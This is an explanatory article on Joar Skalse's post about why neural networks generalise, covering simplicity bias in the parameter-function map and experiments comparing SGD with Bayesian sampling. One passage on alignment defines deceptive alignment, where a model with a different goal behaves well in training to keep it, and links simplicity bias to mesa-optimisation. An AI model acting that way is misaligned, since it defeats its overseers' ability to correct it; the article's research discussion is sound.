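# Joar Skalse's "Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian"

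## The post and the puzzle it addresses

*Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian* is a short post that Joar Skalse published on 29 December 2020 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. It concerns the old question of why neural networks generalise, which means giving right answers on examples they weren't trained on. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training usually adjusts them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and shifts the parameters in a direction that reduces the network's error on that batch. Large networks generalise well, but the standard theory of statistical learning gives little reason to expect this.

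Skalse, who describes himself on his forum profile as a doctoral scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, presents no new result. The post is a few paragraphs long and mostly directs readers to a summary for non-specialists, Chris Mingard's *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian* (2020), and to the three papers behind it. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued that a random setting of a network's parameters is far more likely to yield a simple function than a complex one. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved a related result for very small networks in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared SGD with random sampling and found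 that both reach much the same functions with similar probabilities. The peer-reviewed version of that paper (Mingard, Valle Pérez and colleagues, 2021) appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* seven weeks after the post. Skalse co-wrote the 2019 and 2020 papers but not the 2018 one, and gives the main credit for the work to Mingard and Guillermo Valle-Pérez.

In the post's one paragraph on alignment, Skalse finds it plausible that neural networks, or something like them, will be a component of artificial general intelligence, and thinks researchers will then need to predict how networks behave in new situations. That would require understanding the networks' inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learning method arrive at one function rather than another when both fit the training data. Skalse calls this the key to a range of questions, from why networks work to "the risk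 of mesa-optimisation", but does not say whether the bias in the three papers raises or lowers that risk.

"Mesa-optimisation" was coined in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which Skalse co-wrote eighteen months before the post. The term refers to the case where training produces a model that is itself an optimiser, one that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the objective that training rewarded. Deceptive alignment is the case where a model with a different goal behaves well in training in order to keep that goal.

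In their toy case, an agent learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training, and can be distinguished only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. The training data therefore cannot determine which objective the agent learns, which leaves a role for inductive bias. *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (Evan Hubinger, 2019), which Skalse recommends as further reading, suggests that a strong bias towards simplicity encourages mesa-optimisation.

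### Why good generalisation is surprising

Large networks can compute almost any function, and most functions that fit a given set of training data do badly on new data. Yet training usually ends at a function that does well. A reader of Skalse's post doubted that most fitting functions do badly. The reader argued that more computer programs compute a simple function than a complex one, so a random program that fits the data might do quite well. Skalse gave numbers in reply and explained that "function" here means an input-output relation, which counts once however many programs compute it.

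CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 10 classes, 50,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. A function assigns one of ten labels to each of the 60,000 inputs, so there are 10^60,000 functions. Fitting the training data fixes 50,000 of the labels and leaves the other 10,000 free, so 10^10,000 functions fit perfectly. On average, a function picked at random from these would get a tenth of the test examples right, the same as blind guessing. The standard deviation is only 30 examples in 10,000, and fewer than 10^2,400 of the 10^10,000 functions get at least nine in ten right. Yet good image classifiers routinely do.

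The classical answer is to rule out most functions in advance. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) present the theorem behind this approach in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If a class of functions has finite capacity (roughly, how flexibly it can fit arbitrary data), then with enough training data, very probably every function in the class will have similar error on the training set and on new data. The smaller the capacity, the stronger the guarantee. But a network's capacity grows with its number of parameters, and modern networks have too much capacity for the theorem to guarantee anything useful.

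Valle Pérez and colleagues recount a 2016 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained these networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The networks fitted the random labels in not much more time than they took to fit the true ones. So the same kind of network, trained the same way, can learn a function that generalises well or one that does not generalise at all.

A network must be able to express the right function, but this flexibility doesn't pick that function out from the others that fit the data. People sometimes explain why networks work by citing the theorems that a large enough network can approximate any function. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) calls this explanation misleading, since equivalent theorems hold for histograms.

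Mingard's summary illustrates the difference with five points from a slightly perturbed sine curve. Mingard first fitted them with a polynomial of degree 50, which has 51 parameters, and it generalised poorly. A network with more than 10,000 parameters, fitted to the same points, produced a simple curve that was much closer to a sine, though not quite one. When Mingard added more points away from that curve, the network fitted them all easily, so it could have produced a far more contorted curve the first time.

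So the explanation must be an inductive bias. Many researchers had looked for its source in SGD, for instance in a tendency to settle in flat regions, where small changes to the parameters barely alter the error. Skalse and the other Oxford researchers looked instead at how parameters map to functions.

### Functions, priors and posteriors

Two networks with different parameters compute the same function if they give the same output on every input under consideration. If those inputs were all possible images, a network could express uncountably many functions, and no experiment would ever produce the same one twice. In the 2020 paper, Mingard and colleagues therefore distinguished functions only by the labels they give to the images in a particular dataset. With two classes and a test set of 100 images, each function that fits the training data is represented by a string of 100 zeros and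 ones. The true test labels are not used to distinguish functions, as Skalse explained to a reader who suspected they were.

Valle Pérez and colleagues introduced the parameter-function map, which assigns to each setting of a network's parameters the function the network computes with that setting. Many settings can produce the same function. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes the function f. Mingard describes it as a volume, the share of parameter space that f occupies, with each region weighted by its probability under the random draw.

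Now bring in a training set S. Bayes' rule gives the probability of f in light of the data:

P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

Here P(S|f) is 1 if f gives the right label to every training example and 0 if it gets any of them wrong. P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. For a function that fits S, the formula therefore reduces to

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)

This quantity, the Bayesian posterior, is also what one would get by drawing parameters at random, discarding every network that doesn't fit all the training examples, and seeing which functions remain. P(S) is the same for every function that fits, so any preference among them comes entirely from the prior. If one of these functions has a thousand times the volume of another, it is a thousand times as likely.

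Guess and check would take far too long for large networks, so the probability that matters in practice is P_SGD(f|S), the probability that training by SGD on S from a random starting point ends at f. It measures how large a set of starting points leads to f. Its definition doesn't guarantee that it agrees with P_B(f|S), because SGD moves through parameter space step by step and might systematically favour functions with little volume.

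"Bayesian" in the post's title refers to the finding that the two probabilities are close. It does not mean that a network carries out Bayesian calculations. One reader told Skalse that the title of Mingard's summary had suggested something very different. Skalse granted that the wording was arguably a little misleading and said he had originally wanted to express the idea geometrically, in terms of volumes.

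### A unit with 27 settings

For a small enough network, one can calculate P(f) and P_B(f|S) by hand. One example is a single unit with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w1x1 + w2x2 + b > 0, and 0 otherwise. The parameters w1, w2 and b are each −1, 0 or 1, giving 27 equally likely settings.

There are 16 possible functions from two binary inputs to a binary output, and the settings are spread unevenly over them. Twelve settings give "always 0", four give "always 1", and 11 other functions, including AND and OR, get one setting each. A setting gives "always 0" when the sum can never exceed zero. This is true of eight of the nine settings with b = −1, because the sum can then exceed zero only if both weights and both inputs are 1. The other four "always 0" settings have b = 0 and no positive weight.

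Suppose the training set consists of two examples, (0,0) → 0 and (1,1) → 0. Fourteen settings survive.

| Function | Settings | Prior | Fits the training set | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 | 44% | yes | 86% |
| 1 only for (1,0) | 1 | 4% | yes | 7% |
| 1 only for (0,1) | 1 | 4% | yes | 7% |
| XOR: 1 for (1,0) and (0,1) | 0 | 0% | yes | 0% |
| Always 1 | 4 | 15% | no | 0% |
| Nine others, together | 9 | 33% | no | 0% |

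P(S) is 14/27, so the posterior for "always 0" is 12/27 divided by 14/27, or 86%. If the four functions that fit the data were equally likely, it would be 25%. Both calculations use the same data, so the difference comes entirely from how many settings produce each function.

Whether this helps depends on the true function. If it is "always 0", a random survivor gets 93% of the unseen labels right on average, compared with 50% for a random pick among the four relations. If it is "1 only for (1,0)", the survivors average 50%, so the bias doesn't help. If it is XOR, they average 7%, which is much worse than guessing.

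Sterkenburg and colleagues object to recent explanations of generalisation on similar grounds. In the classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a whole class of functions to good generalisation. They argue that no such theorem supports explanations based on the simplicity of the individual function, and that using the familiar word "simplicity" hides a substantive assumption. The Oxford researchers do state such an assumption, which is that the functions people want networks to learn are mostly simple or structured. This is reasonable for photographs of cats and ships, but the volume count does not establish it.

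Unlike real networks, the toy unit cannot express XOR, even with finer weights. XOR requires b ≤ 0, w1 + b > 0, w2 + b > 0 and w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0. Adding the second and third inequalities gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. Since w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0, b would have to be positive, which contradicts b ≤ 0. Some of the unit's preference for "always 0" therefore has the classical explanation, a restriction on what the unit can compute. This explains only a little of the preference, because "always 0" would still have a probability of only 33% if XOR were excluded and the remaining functions were equally likely.

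Limits on which functions a network can express explain almost nothing about why the networks in the papers generalise. Valle Pérez and colleagues took many of their samples from a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and checked that it can express almost all of the 2^128 functions on seven bits, including XOR-like ones. A bound that Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 guarantees that a network with two hidden layers can express all of these functions once its width reaches 40.

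## Theory and untrained networks: why simple functions fill more of parameter space

The theoretical case for a simplicity bias rests on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. A function from seven binary inputs to one binary output can be written as a 128-bit string by listing its output for each possible input in a fixed order. The function that always outputs 0 becomes 128 zeros, which a very short program can print. For most 128-bit strings, the shortest program is not much shorter than one that contains the whole string. No algorithm can calculate K(x) for every x, so experimenters use substitutes.

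### From many settings to a short program

In the comments below *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*, Skalse sketched why functions that fill a large volume of parameter space should be simple. The argument, known as the Levin bound, assumes a finite number of parameter settings, all equally likely.

1. Give every function a code word of zeros and ones, with shorter words for functions that more settings produce. A standard construction, the Huffman code, gives f a word of about log2(1/P(f)) bits. For the unit with 27 settings, the formula gives 1.2 bits for "always 0", which has 12 settings, and 4.8 bits for AND, which has one.
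2. Write a program that goes through all the settings, works out which function each one produces, and rebuilds the code from the counts. It might run for longer than the age of the universe, but K depends only on a program's length. This one has to contain little more than the parameter-function map and the number of settings.
3. Add the code word for f, so that the program can look it up and print f. If the rest of the program takes c bits, then K(f) ≤ log2(1/P(f)) + c.
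4. Rearrange this to get P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f)+c).

A complex function therefore can't have a large volume if c is small compared with the function's complexity. For neural networks, c is usually small enough, because a few lines of code can specify a network with millions of parameters.

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a more practical version, which Dingle and colleagues published in 2018:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x)+b)

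x is an output of the map, K̃ is a computable approximation of K, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on x. For the bound to apply, the map must be much simpler than its typical outputs, many inputs must lead to the same output, and the inputs must come from a uniform or other simple distribution. Dingle and colleagues found that the bound worked well for very different maps, including one from RNA sequences to their folded shapes and one used to price financial options.

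Neural networks fit these conditions only loosely, because theorists usually treat parameters as real numbers, which allows infinitely many settings. A reader pointed out to Skalse that computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of settings is actually finite. Skalse agreed but was unsure whether this was the informative way to look at it, and treated the theorem mainly as support for an intuition.

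The larger limitation is that the bound only sets an upper limit on each function's probability. A map with no bias, which gives each of the 2^128 functions on seven bits the same probability, 2^−128, still satisfies the bound because K(f) is never much more than 128. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument doesn't prove that a map is biased. It implies that if there is a bias, the functions it makes more probable will be simple.

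The bound does not guarantee that any particular simple function has a large volume, either. Chris Mingard agreed in the comments on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a forum post that summarises the research, writing that the papers show that functions with large volumes are simple, but not that simple functions have large volumes. Dingle and colleagues also derived statistical lower bounds, which imply that outputs produced by random sampling will typically lie close to the upper bound. A simple function can lie far below the upper bound, but random sampling will seldom produce one.

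Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, found the coding argument unconvincing partly because it seemed to apply to any machine learning method. Skalse replied that it applies only to methods with many parameter settings per function, a simple map from parameters to functions, and some bias to begin with. Skalse didn't see it as a flaw that the argument covers more than neural networks, but accepted that it doesn't identify the mechanism in any particular case.

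### A proof for the perceptron

In their 2019 paper, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that a bias exists in one very small network, the perceptron. This is the unit from the 27-setting example, but with n binary inputs, weights of any size and no constant term b. Let t be the number of the 2^n possible inputs for which the unit outputs 1. If each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever its size and whatever the other weights, then every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^−n.

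The case of two inputs shows why. Both weights are negative a quarter of the time, giving t = 0, and both are positive a quarter of the time, giving t = 3. Otherwise the signs differ, and the input with the positive weight gives a 1 on its own. If the positive weight is larger in size than the negative one, the two inputs together also give a 1, so t = 2. If it is smaller, t = 1. Each of these last two cases has a probability of a quarter.

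With seven inputs, "always 0" therefore has a probability of 1/128, compared with 2^−128 if all functions were equally likely. The functions that output 1 for exactly half of the inputs together also have a probability of 1/128, but it is divided among a great many functions. So a typical lopsided function, one that gives nearly the same answer everywhere, has a much larger volume than a typical balanced one. The researchers also proved that adding layers of ReLU units, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, strengthens this bias.

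Lopsidedness is a crude kind of simplicity, since a string like 010101... is very simple but has equal numbers of 0s and 1s. In the comments on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, Mingard called the proven bias "fairly trivial" and noted that the theorem doesn't explain why a function like this turns up more often than other balanced ones. The evidence that it does comes from experiments. In samples of random networks, the researchers often saw a further bias toward simpler functions among those with the same t.

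### Counting functions in random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for the bias directly in their seven-input network with ReLU hidden units. They randomly sampled up to 10^10 parameter settings, recorded which function each one produced, and ranked the functions by how often they appeared. The frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample could reveal. Switching between normal and uniform distributions for the parameters, or changing their spread, made very little difference.

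The curve closely followed a form of Zipf's law with no adjustable constants, in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(r ln N), where N = 2^128 is the number of possible functions. If this holds for all N functions, the most common has a probability of about 1% and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. But a sample of 10^10 can directly show only about ten of those orders of magnitude, so the rest are extrapolated.

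Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which uses the same idea as file compression and counts how many new patterns appear as one reads through a string. All the functions with high probability had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. More probable functions also tended to be simpler by other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and how readily its output changes when an input changes. The measures agreed broadly but not completely, and the researchers left open which best captures the regularities of real data.

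They also tested a larger case, a convolutional network labelling 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10. Each random setting of the parameters produced one labelling of the pictures. With so many pictures, no labelling is likely to appear twice, so they couldn't estimate probabilities by counting. They instead used a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact for suitable networks as their layers grow infinitely wide. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of pictures whose label would change if the picture were slightly altered. Labellings with a low ratio were much more probable. This extends the finding to a realistic architecture, though the volumes are estimated and simplicity is measured differently.

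A theorem from the PAC-Bayes branch of learning theory connects such a prior to error on new data. Suppose that the training set S has m examples and that one draws functions from the Bayesian posterior. For tasks with two classes, the average error ε of these functions satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set. What matters is P(S), the probability that a random network fits all the training labels. Take 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01. If all functions are equally likely, P(S) is 2^−10,000, or about 10^−3,010, and the theorem guarantees only an error of at most 50%, which is no better than guessing. If the prior raises P(S) to 10^−434, the guarantee improves to just under 10%. A prior can thus make good generalisation very likely even though a random network would practically never fit the data.

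Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated such bounds for fully connected and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The bounds were fairly tight and rose and fell with the true error. To apply them to trained networks, they had to assume that SGD samples the region of perfect fit close to uniformly, an assumption for which the theorem provides no support.

### Weakening the bias

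Showing that networks have a simplicity bias and that they generalise doesn't establish that one causes the other. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023; revised version in *Nature Communications*, 2025) identifies this as a weakness of the earlier work. With ReLU units, the bias hardly changes whichever way the parameters are drawn, so researchers couldn't weaken it and see whether generalisation suffered.

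They got around this by using tanh units, whose output is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. With small weights, such a network is in an "ordered" regime, where differences between inputs tend to shrink from layer to layer, while larger weights make it "chaotic", so that small differences grow. The researchers controlled the regime by varying σ_w, the standard deviation of the random weights. Their networks had ten layers of 40 units and seven binary inputs. At σ_w = 1 the prior closely resembled that of a ReLU network, and at σ_w = 8 the preference for simple functions was weaker.

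They trained both networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly, tested them on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. On the simpler targets, the σ_w = 8 network made significantly more errors than the σ_w = 1 network. It usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the σ_w = 1 network usually learned simpler ones. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

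The σ_w = 8 network still had a strong bias by most standards. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But this was not enough to outweigh the number of complex functions. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If it also halves each function's probability, every level of complexity has the same total probability. If it multiplies each function's probability by 0.6 instead, the total grows by a fifth with every bit, or by a factor of about 9,000 over 50 bits.

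In the σ_w = 1 network, the two effects nearly cancelled, and the total was almost the same at every level of complexity. In the σ_w = 8 network, complex functions dominated. So individual simple functions fill more of parameter space than individual complex ones, but simple functions as a group need not. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* says that "most of the volume" belongs to simple mappings. That claim is too strong given these figures, unless "simple" only means simpler than a function picked at random.

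Another experiment set an external limit on complexity and discarded any learned function that exceeded it. The random learner's error rose steadily as the limit was raised further above the target's complexity. The σ_w = 1 network's error barely changed, because the network rarely learned the more complex functions that a higher limit allowed. Its prior had much the same effect as restricting capacity in classical learning theory, but without ruling out any function.

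Changing σ_w also changes where SGD starts, so the difference in errors isn't enough to show that the prior was responsible. As further evidence, Mingard and colleagues combined each network's measured prior with the chance that functions of a given complexity would fit the data, which doesn't depend on SGD. The result matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions the trained networks learned. This is the best evidence that the bias matters for generalisation, though it comes from functions on seven bits.

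### Which kind of simplicity?

The commenter nostalgebraist objected that these experiments start from the wrong baseline, in which all functions between two finite sets are equally likely and any departure from this counts as a bias. That baseline makes sense if the inputs are unrelated objects, but images can be close to each other or far apart, and almost any learning method makes some use of this. Functions that give similar outputs for similar inputs are a tiny fraction of all functions. If they happen to score as simple on a complexity measure, any method that favors them will appear to have a simplicity bias.

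Nostalgebraist applied this to the perceptron. A random function labels each input independently, but each weight in a perceptron pushes the outputs for many inputs in the same direction. Functions that give most inputs the same label are therefore common. On this view, the theorem is correct but does little to explain how neural networks differ from other methods.

Skalse answered that finite functions are only a proxy, used because sampling requires it. Since several measures of complexity give much the same result, Skalse expected the ideal measure to do so as well. Nostalgebraist replied that measures may agree about binary strings and still all miss something lost in the conversion to them. For example, if the normal distribution were chopped into a trillion pieces and scattered along the number line, a measure that ignores distance would rate the result as no more complex than the original,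 although it would be far harder to describe, even approximately.

The CIFAR-10 check partly answers this objection, because the critical sample ratio does depend on distances between images. But the ratio measures something close to smoothness, and another commenter argued that the bias is only toward smoothness. A preference for smooth functions helps a network fill the gaps between training examples, but it may not help when the pattern is simple in some other way, such as being generated by a short program.

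Skalse defended the relevance of Kolmogorov complexity but conceded that some very simple functions have small volumes in parameter space. Examples include recognising palindromes and the identity function, which copies a string of bits from input to output. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before, doesn't learn the identity function properly. If it is trained to copy only odd numbers written in binary, it fails on even ones. The last bit of an odd number is always 1, so the training data fit "always output 1" as well as "copy the last bit". People see at once that every output bit follows the same rule, but such a network has no compact way to represent this.

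These cases don't contradict the coding bound, which allows simple functions to have little volume, but they rule out the idea that networks favour whatever has a short program. Smoothness isn't quite the right description either, since, as Skalse pointed out, the identity function is very smooth. Circuit size, the number of elementary logical operations a function needs, may come closer. A program can repeat a procedure a thousand times with one extra line, but a network without loops needs new units for each repetition. In 2023 Skalse expected fully connected networks to favour functions with small circuits, or something close to that, but thought this still had to be verified. Other architectures would favour different functions, and Skalse suggested that much of the work on new architectures consists of letting networks "see" more kinds of function.

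### Redundancy and singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, also starts from the fact that many parameter settings can produce the same function. It assigns each setting a number λ, the local learning coefficient, which measures how many parameters effectively matter near that setting. The more redundancy there is, the lower λ. Given enough data, the Bayesian posterior concentrates where λ is low. Some expositions went on to equate low λ with simple functions and simple functions with good generalisation. Skalse attacked this step in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), with a model that has 15 parameters but can produce only polynomials of degree four:

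f(x) = θ1 + θ2θ3x + θ4θ5θ6x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10x³ + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15x⁴

Suppose the only training example is that f(1) = 1. The constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit. Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more changes to the parameters leave it the same, so this model would be biased toward the more complex function.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, wasn't sure that λ came out this way, and it doesn't. Each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ is 5/2 for both functions. A product of five random numbers is more often near 0 than near 1, so random settings of this model favour the constant. But Skalse's argument needs only one model that behaves as described, and f(x) = θ1 + (1 − θ2²)x⁴ does. In that model, λ is 3/4 for x⁴ and 1 for the constant function 1. Murfet granted that such models exist, but replied that λ measures how much information it takes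 to specify a function ever more precisely within a particular model, and was never meant to measure the complexity of the function in itself.

Murfet then separated two puzzles. One is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all, and Murfet thought the theory came close to resolving that. The other is why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data, which Murfet agreed the theory doesn't yet explain. The theory does narrow this second problem by expressing the error on new data in terms of λ and a few other quantities, so one can ask why these are low for neural networks. Skalse accepted that this was a real advance, but thought studying the parameter-function map would get closer to an answer.

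Other commenters thought the polynomial too artificial to matter and expected λ to track simplicity fairly well in real networks. Skalse also expected λ to do so, but argued that this is an additional assumption about neural networks and doesn't follow from the mathematics of redundancy. One reader also corrected Skalse's remark that adding parameters to a polynomial tends to make it generalise worse. In many regression tasks, adding higher powers improves the predictions again once the polynomial has more than enough parameters to fit the data, so polynomials and networks differ less sharply than Skalse suggested.

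Skalse also objected that the theory's main results concern unlimited data, where classical learning theory already explains generalisation. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a later forum post, supports part of this objection, saying that the theory's approximations may be very far off for networks with many parameters and a finite amount of data. Defenders answer that such approximations often work well long before the limit of unlimited data, and that experiments are needed to find out when they do. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, questioned whether Skalse's preferred explanation is opposed to singular learning theory at all. Because it also concerns how models with redundant parameters learn, Forré would count it as part of the theory, and he saw nothing to prevent researchers from investigating how it relates to λ.

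## Experiments on trained networks: does gradient descent sample like a Bayesian?

Networks with randomly drawn parameters favour simple functions, but in practice networks are trained with SGD. This bias can explain why trained networks generalise only if SGD preserves it, so that P_SGD(f|S), the probability that training on S ends at a function f, is close to the Bayesian posterior P_B(f|S). In a 2020 paper, Mingard and colleagues estimated both probabilities for the same functions.

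### The 2020 comparison

The main experiment used MNIST, with the digits sorted into odd and even, and a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. The researchers trained the network on 10,000 images from a random starting point and stopped after the first pass through the data that left it with no training errors. They then recorded its labels for 100 test images and used those labels to identify the function. They repeated this a million times and estimated P_SGD from how often each function appeared.

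Mingard and colleagues estimated P_B with a Gaussian process, as Valle Pérez and colleagues had done for untrained networks. Counting wouldn't have worked, because a random network would practically never label 10,000 images correctly. In a network with random parameters and very wide layers, each output is a sum of many small random contributions, so it approximately follows a normal distribution. The outputs for several images together follow a joint normal distribution. Their correlations depend only on the images, the architecture and the way the parameters are drawn, and can be calculated without building a network. Standard formulas then give the distribution of the test outputs given the training outputs. Mingard and colleagues took a million samples from that distribution and labelled positive outputs "odd" and the rest "even".

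This differs slightly from guess and check, which accepts any output with the right sign. The formulas require raw outputs close to +1 or −1 on the training images, which is also the target for a network trained to minimise squared error. In other experiments, the researchers conditioned only on the labels. This is closer to the definition of P_B but needed a further approximation, and the match was somewhat looser.

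There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images, and the network could express all of them while fitting the training set. Yet the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of P_SGD and 99.96% of P_B, and the two probabilities of a shared function typically differed by less than a factor of ten. On this task, SGD had a mean test error of 1.88%, slightly worse than the 1.61% for the Gaussian process, which estimates random sampling. Only about one labelling in 10^25 has three errors or fewer, so the prior was enough to concentrate the probability on a tiny fraction of the possible labellings.

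Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network trained on film reviews, and a small set of radar measurements, using several variants of SGD. The agreement became much tighter as they increased the MNIST training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images. A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter suggested that SGD might stop at the edge of the region of perfect fit, while random sampling covers all of it. Skalse replied that the researchers had also continued training well past a perfect fit, for 64 more passes in one experiment, and that this made little difference.

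The small test set limits these experiments. Doubling it to 200 images would roughly square the number of trained networks needed, from a million to a trillion. The researchers also couldn't measure P_SGD for functions that generalise badly, because SGD almost never reached them, so it is only a conjecture that SGD avoids these functions as strongly as random sampling does.

### Why the two probabilities might match

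Mingard and colleagues explain the match by comparing the region of parameter space where the network computes a function f with f's basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to f. A function with a larger region will usually have a larger basin. The details of the optimiser might make a basin 100 times larger or smaller than expected from the size of the region, but this hardly matters if the regions of different functions differ in size by a factor of 10^20.

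They point to a similar pattern in biology, where evolution tends to find the RNA shapes that random sequences produce most often. This makes the explanation more plausible, but the argument is still heuristic. It also implies that the match should weaken when the volumes differ less.

The researchers checked this by randomising 20% of the training labels, which makes P_B less concentrated. With 50 test images, the functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of P_B but only 24.3% of P_SGD. SGD found almost all the functions with high posterior probability, but also many with low posterior probability. The mean error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.80% for the Gaussian process. So SGD doesn't behave like a Bayesian sampler on all data, and the close match on clean MNIST depends on the labels following a strong pattern.

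### How much does SGD add?

The optimiser's settings matter even on clean data. P_B doesn't depend on the batch size (the number of examples used for each adjustment), so any effect of changing the batch size must come from training. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the mean error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Taking steps four times as large reduced it to 2.14%. These networks used cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error for classification. With squared error, larger batches improved generalisation instead.

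Mingard and colleagues distinguish why large networks generalise at all from how to make them generalise better. A random function that fits the training data would have an error of about 50%, so errors of 1.13% and 2.67% both count as successes for the prior. The difference still matters to someone choosing between the two settings, since the better one makes less than half as many errors.

The researchers plotted their results on logarithmic axes that cover several orders of magnitude, which makes such effects easy to miss. A tenfold disagreement looks modest on these axes, but it could mean that SGD learns a function half of the time instead of a twentieth of the time. One reader of Skalse's post complained that many of the plots were far from equality and had no statistical measure of fit. The reader argued that they showed that the architecture contributes a bias, but not that SGD contributes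 none. After a rough calculation from the figures, the reader accepted that the great majority of the bias comes from the prior.

Skalse agreed that SGD "definitely" makes a contribution, which varies with training time, step size and batch size, but considered it small compared with that of the parameter-function map. Skalse also noted that SGD resembles random sampling only for some ways of choosing the starting parameters. It will not if every parameter starts at zero, for instance.

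The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* raises the more serious objection that Gaussian process models leave out feature learning, in which units inside a network come to represent useful things such as curves, elements of grammar or cats. At infinite width, conditioning on the training data changes the distribution of the weights only in the last layer, and the earlier layers stay random. A Gaussian process might therefore match a trained network on MNIST only because MNIST is easy enough to solve without learned features.

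Skalse had two replies to doubts about the Gaussian process. First, other researchers had applied the method to large image architectures such as ResNet50, and it seemed to work well. Second, a method flexible enough to fit anything should, by default, not generalise at all. Neural networks and Gaussian processes both generalise, and their results correspond fairly closely, so it would be strange if they generalised for completely different reasons.

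Mingard added that the Gaussian process served only to calculate volumes. A randomly sampled network of limited width might still need useful features in its early layers to fit difficult data. Mingard conjectured that features allow a network to be smaller but don't in themselves improve its inductive bias, and wanted a rigorous comparison at finite width before accepting this. The evidence in 2020 was mixed. The 2020 paper acknowledges that Wenzel and colleagues, who sampled finite networks by Monte Carlo methods that year, found larger differences from SGD.

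Later work that Mingard co-wrote weakens Skalse's second reply. In *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*, Göring, London and colleagues report that neural networks sometimes outperform kernel methods, which include these Gaussian processes, by orders of magnitude, and they attribute this to feature learning. On such tasks, a Gaussian process is a poor model of what training does. Random sampling of finite networks could still do well, but one would have to sample them to find out.

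### Guess and check on finite networks

In *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2022), Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up most of the volume. They drew random networks until some fitted a small training set, then compared these with networks trained by SGD. Scaling up a ReLU network's weights can lower its loss without changing its answers, so they adjusted the loss for the size of the weights. Random and SGD-trained networks with similar adjusted loss had similar test accuracy. They concluded that SGD's own bias was secondary in explaining generalisation.

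Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this agreement to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes the weights unusually large. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is very low once every label is right, and SGD nearly stops. The larger scale doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same positive number doesn't change the network's predicted labels.

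Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 small convolutional networks for each method. With the large weights, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same. Training the guess-and-check networks further with SGD almost always improved them.

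A random function that fits the 16 images would get about 50% of the test images right. The architecture alone accounts for a substantial rise to about 83%, and SGD eliminates more than three quarters of the remaining errors. Wider networks improved SGD's results but left those of guess and check mostly unchanged, so the volume hypothesis can't explain why wider networks do better with SGD in these experiments. Extra layers made guess and check worse and either hurt SGD or had no effect on it.

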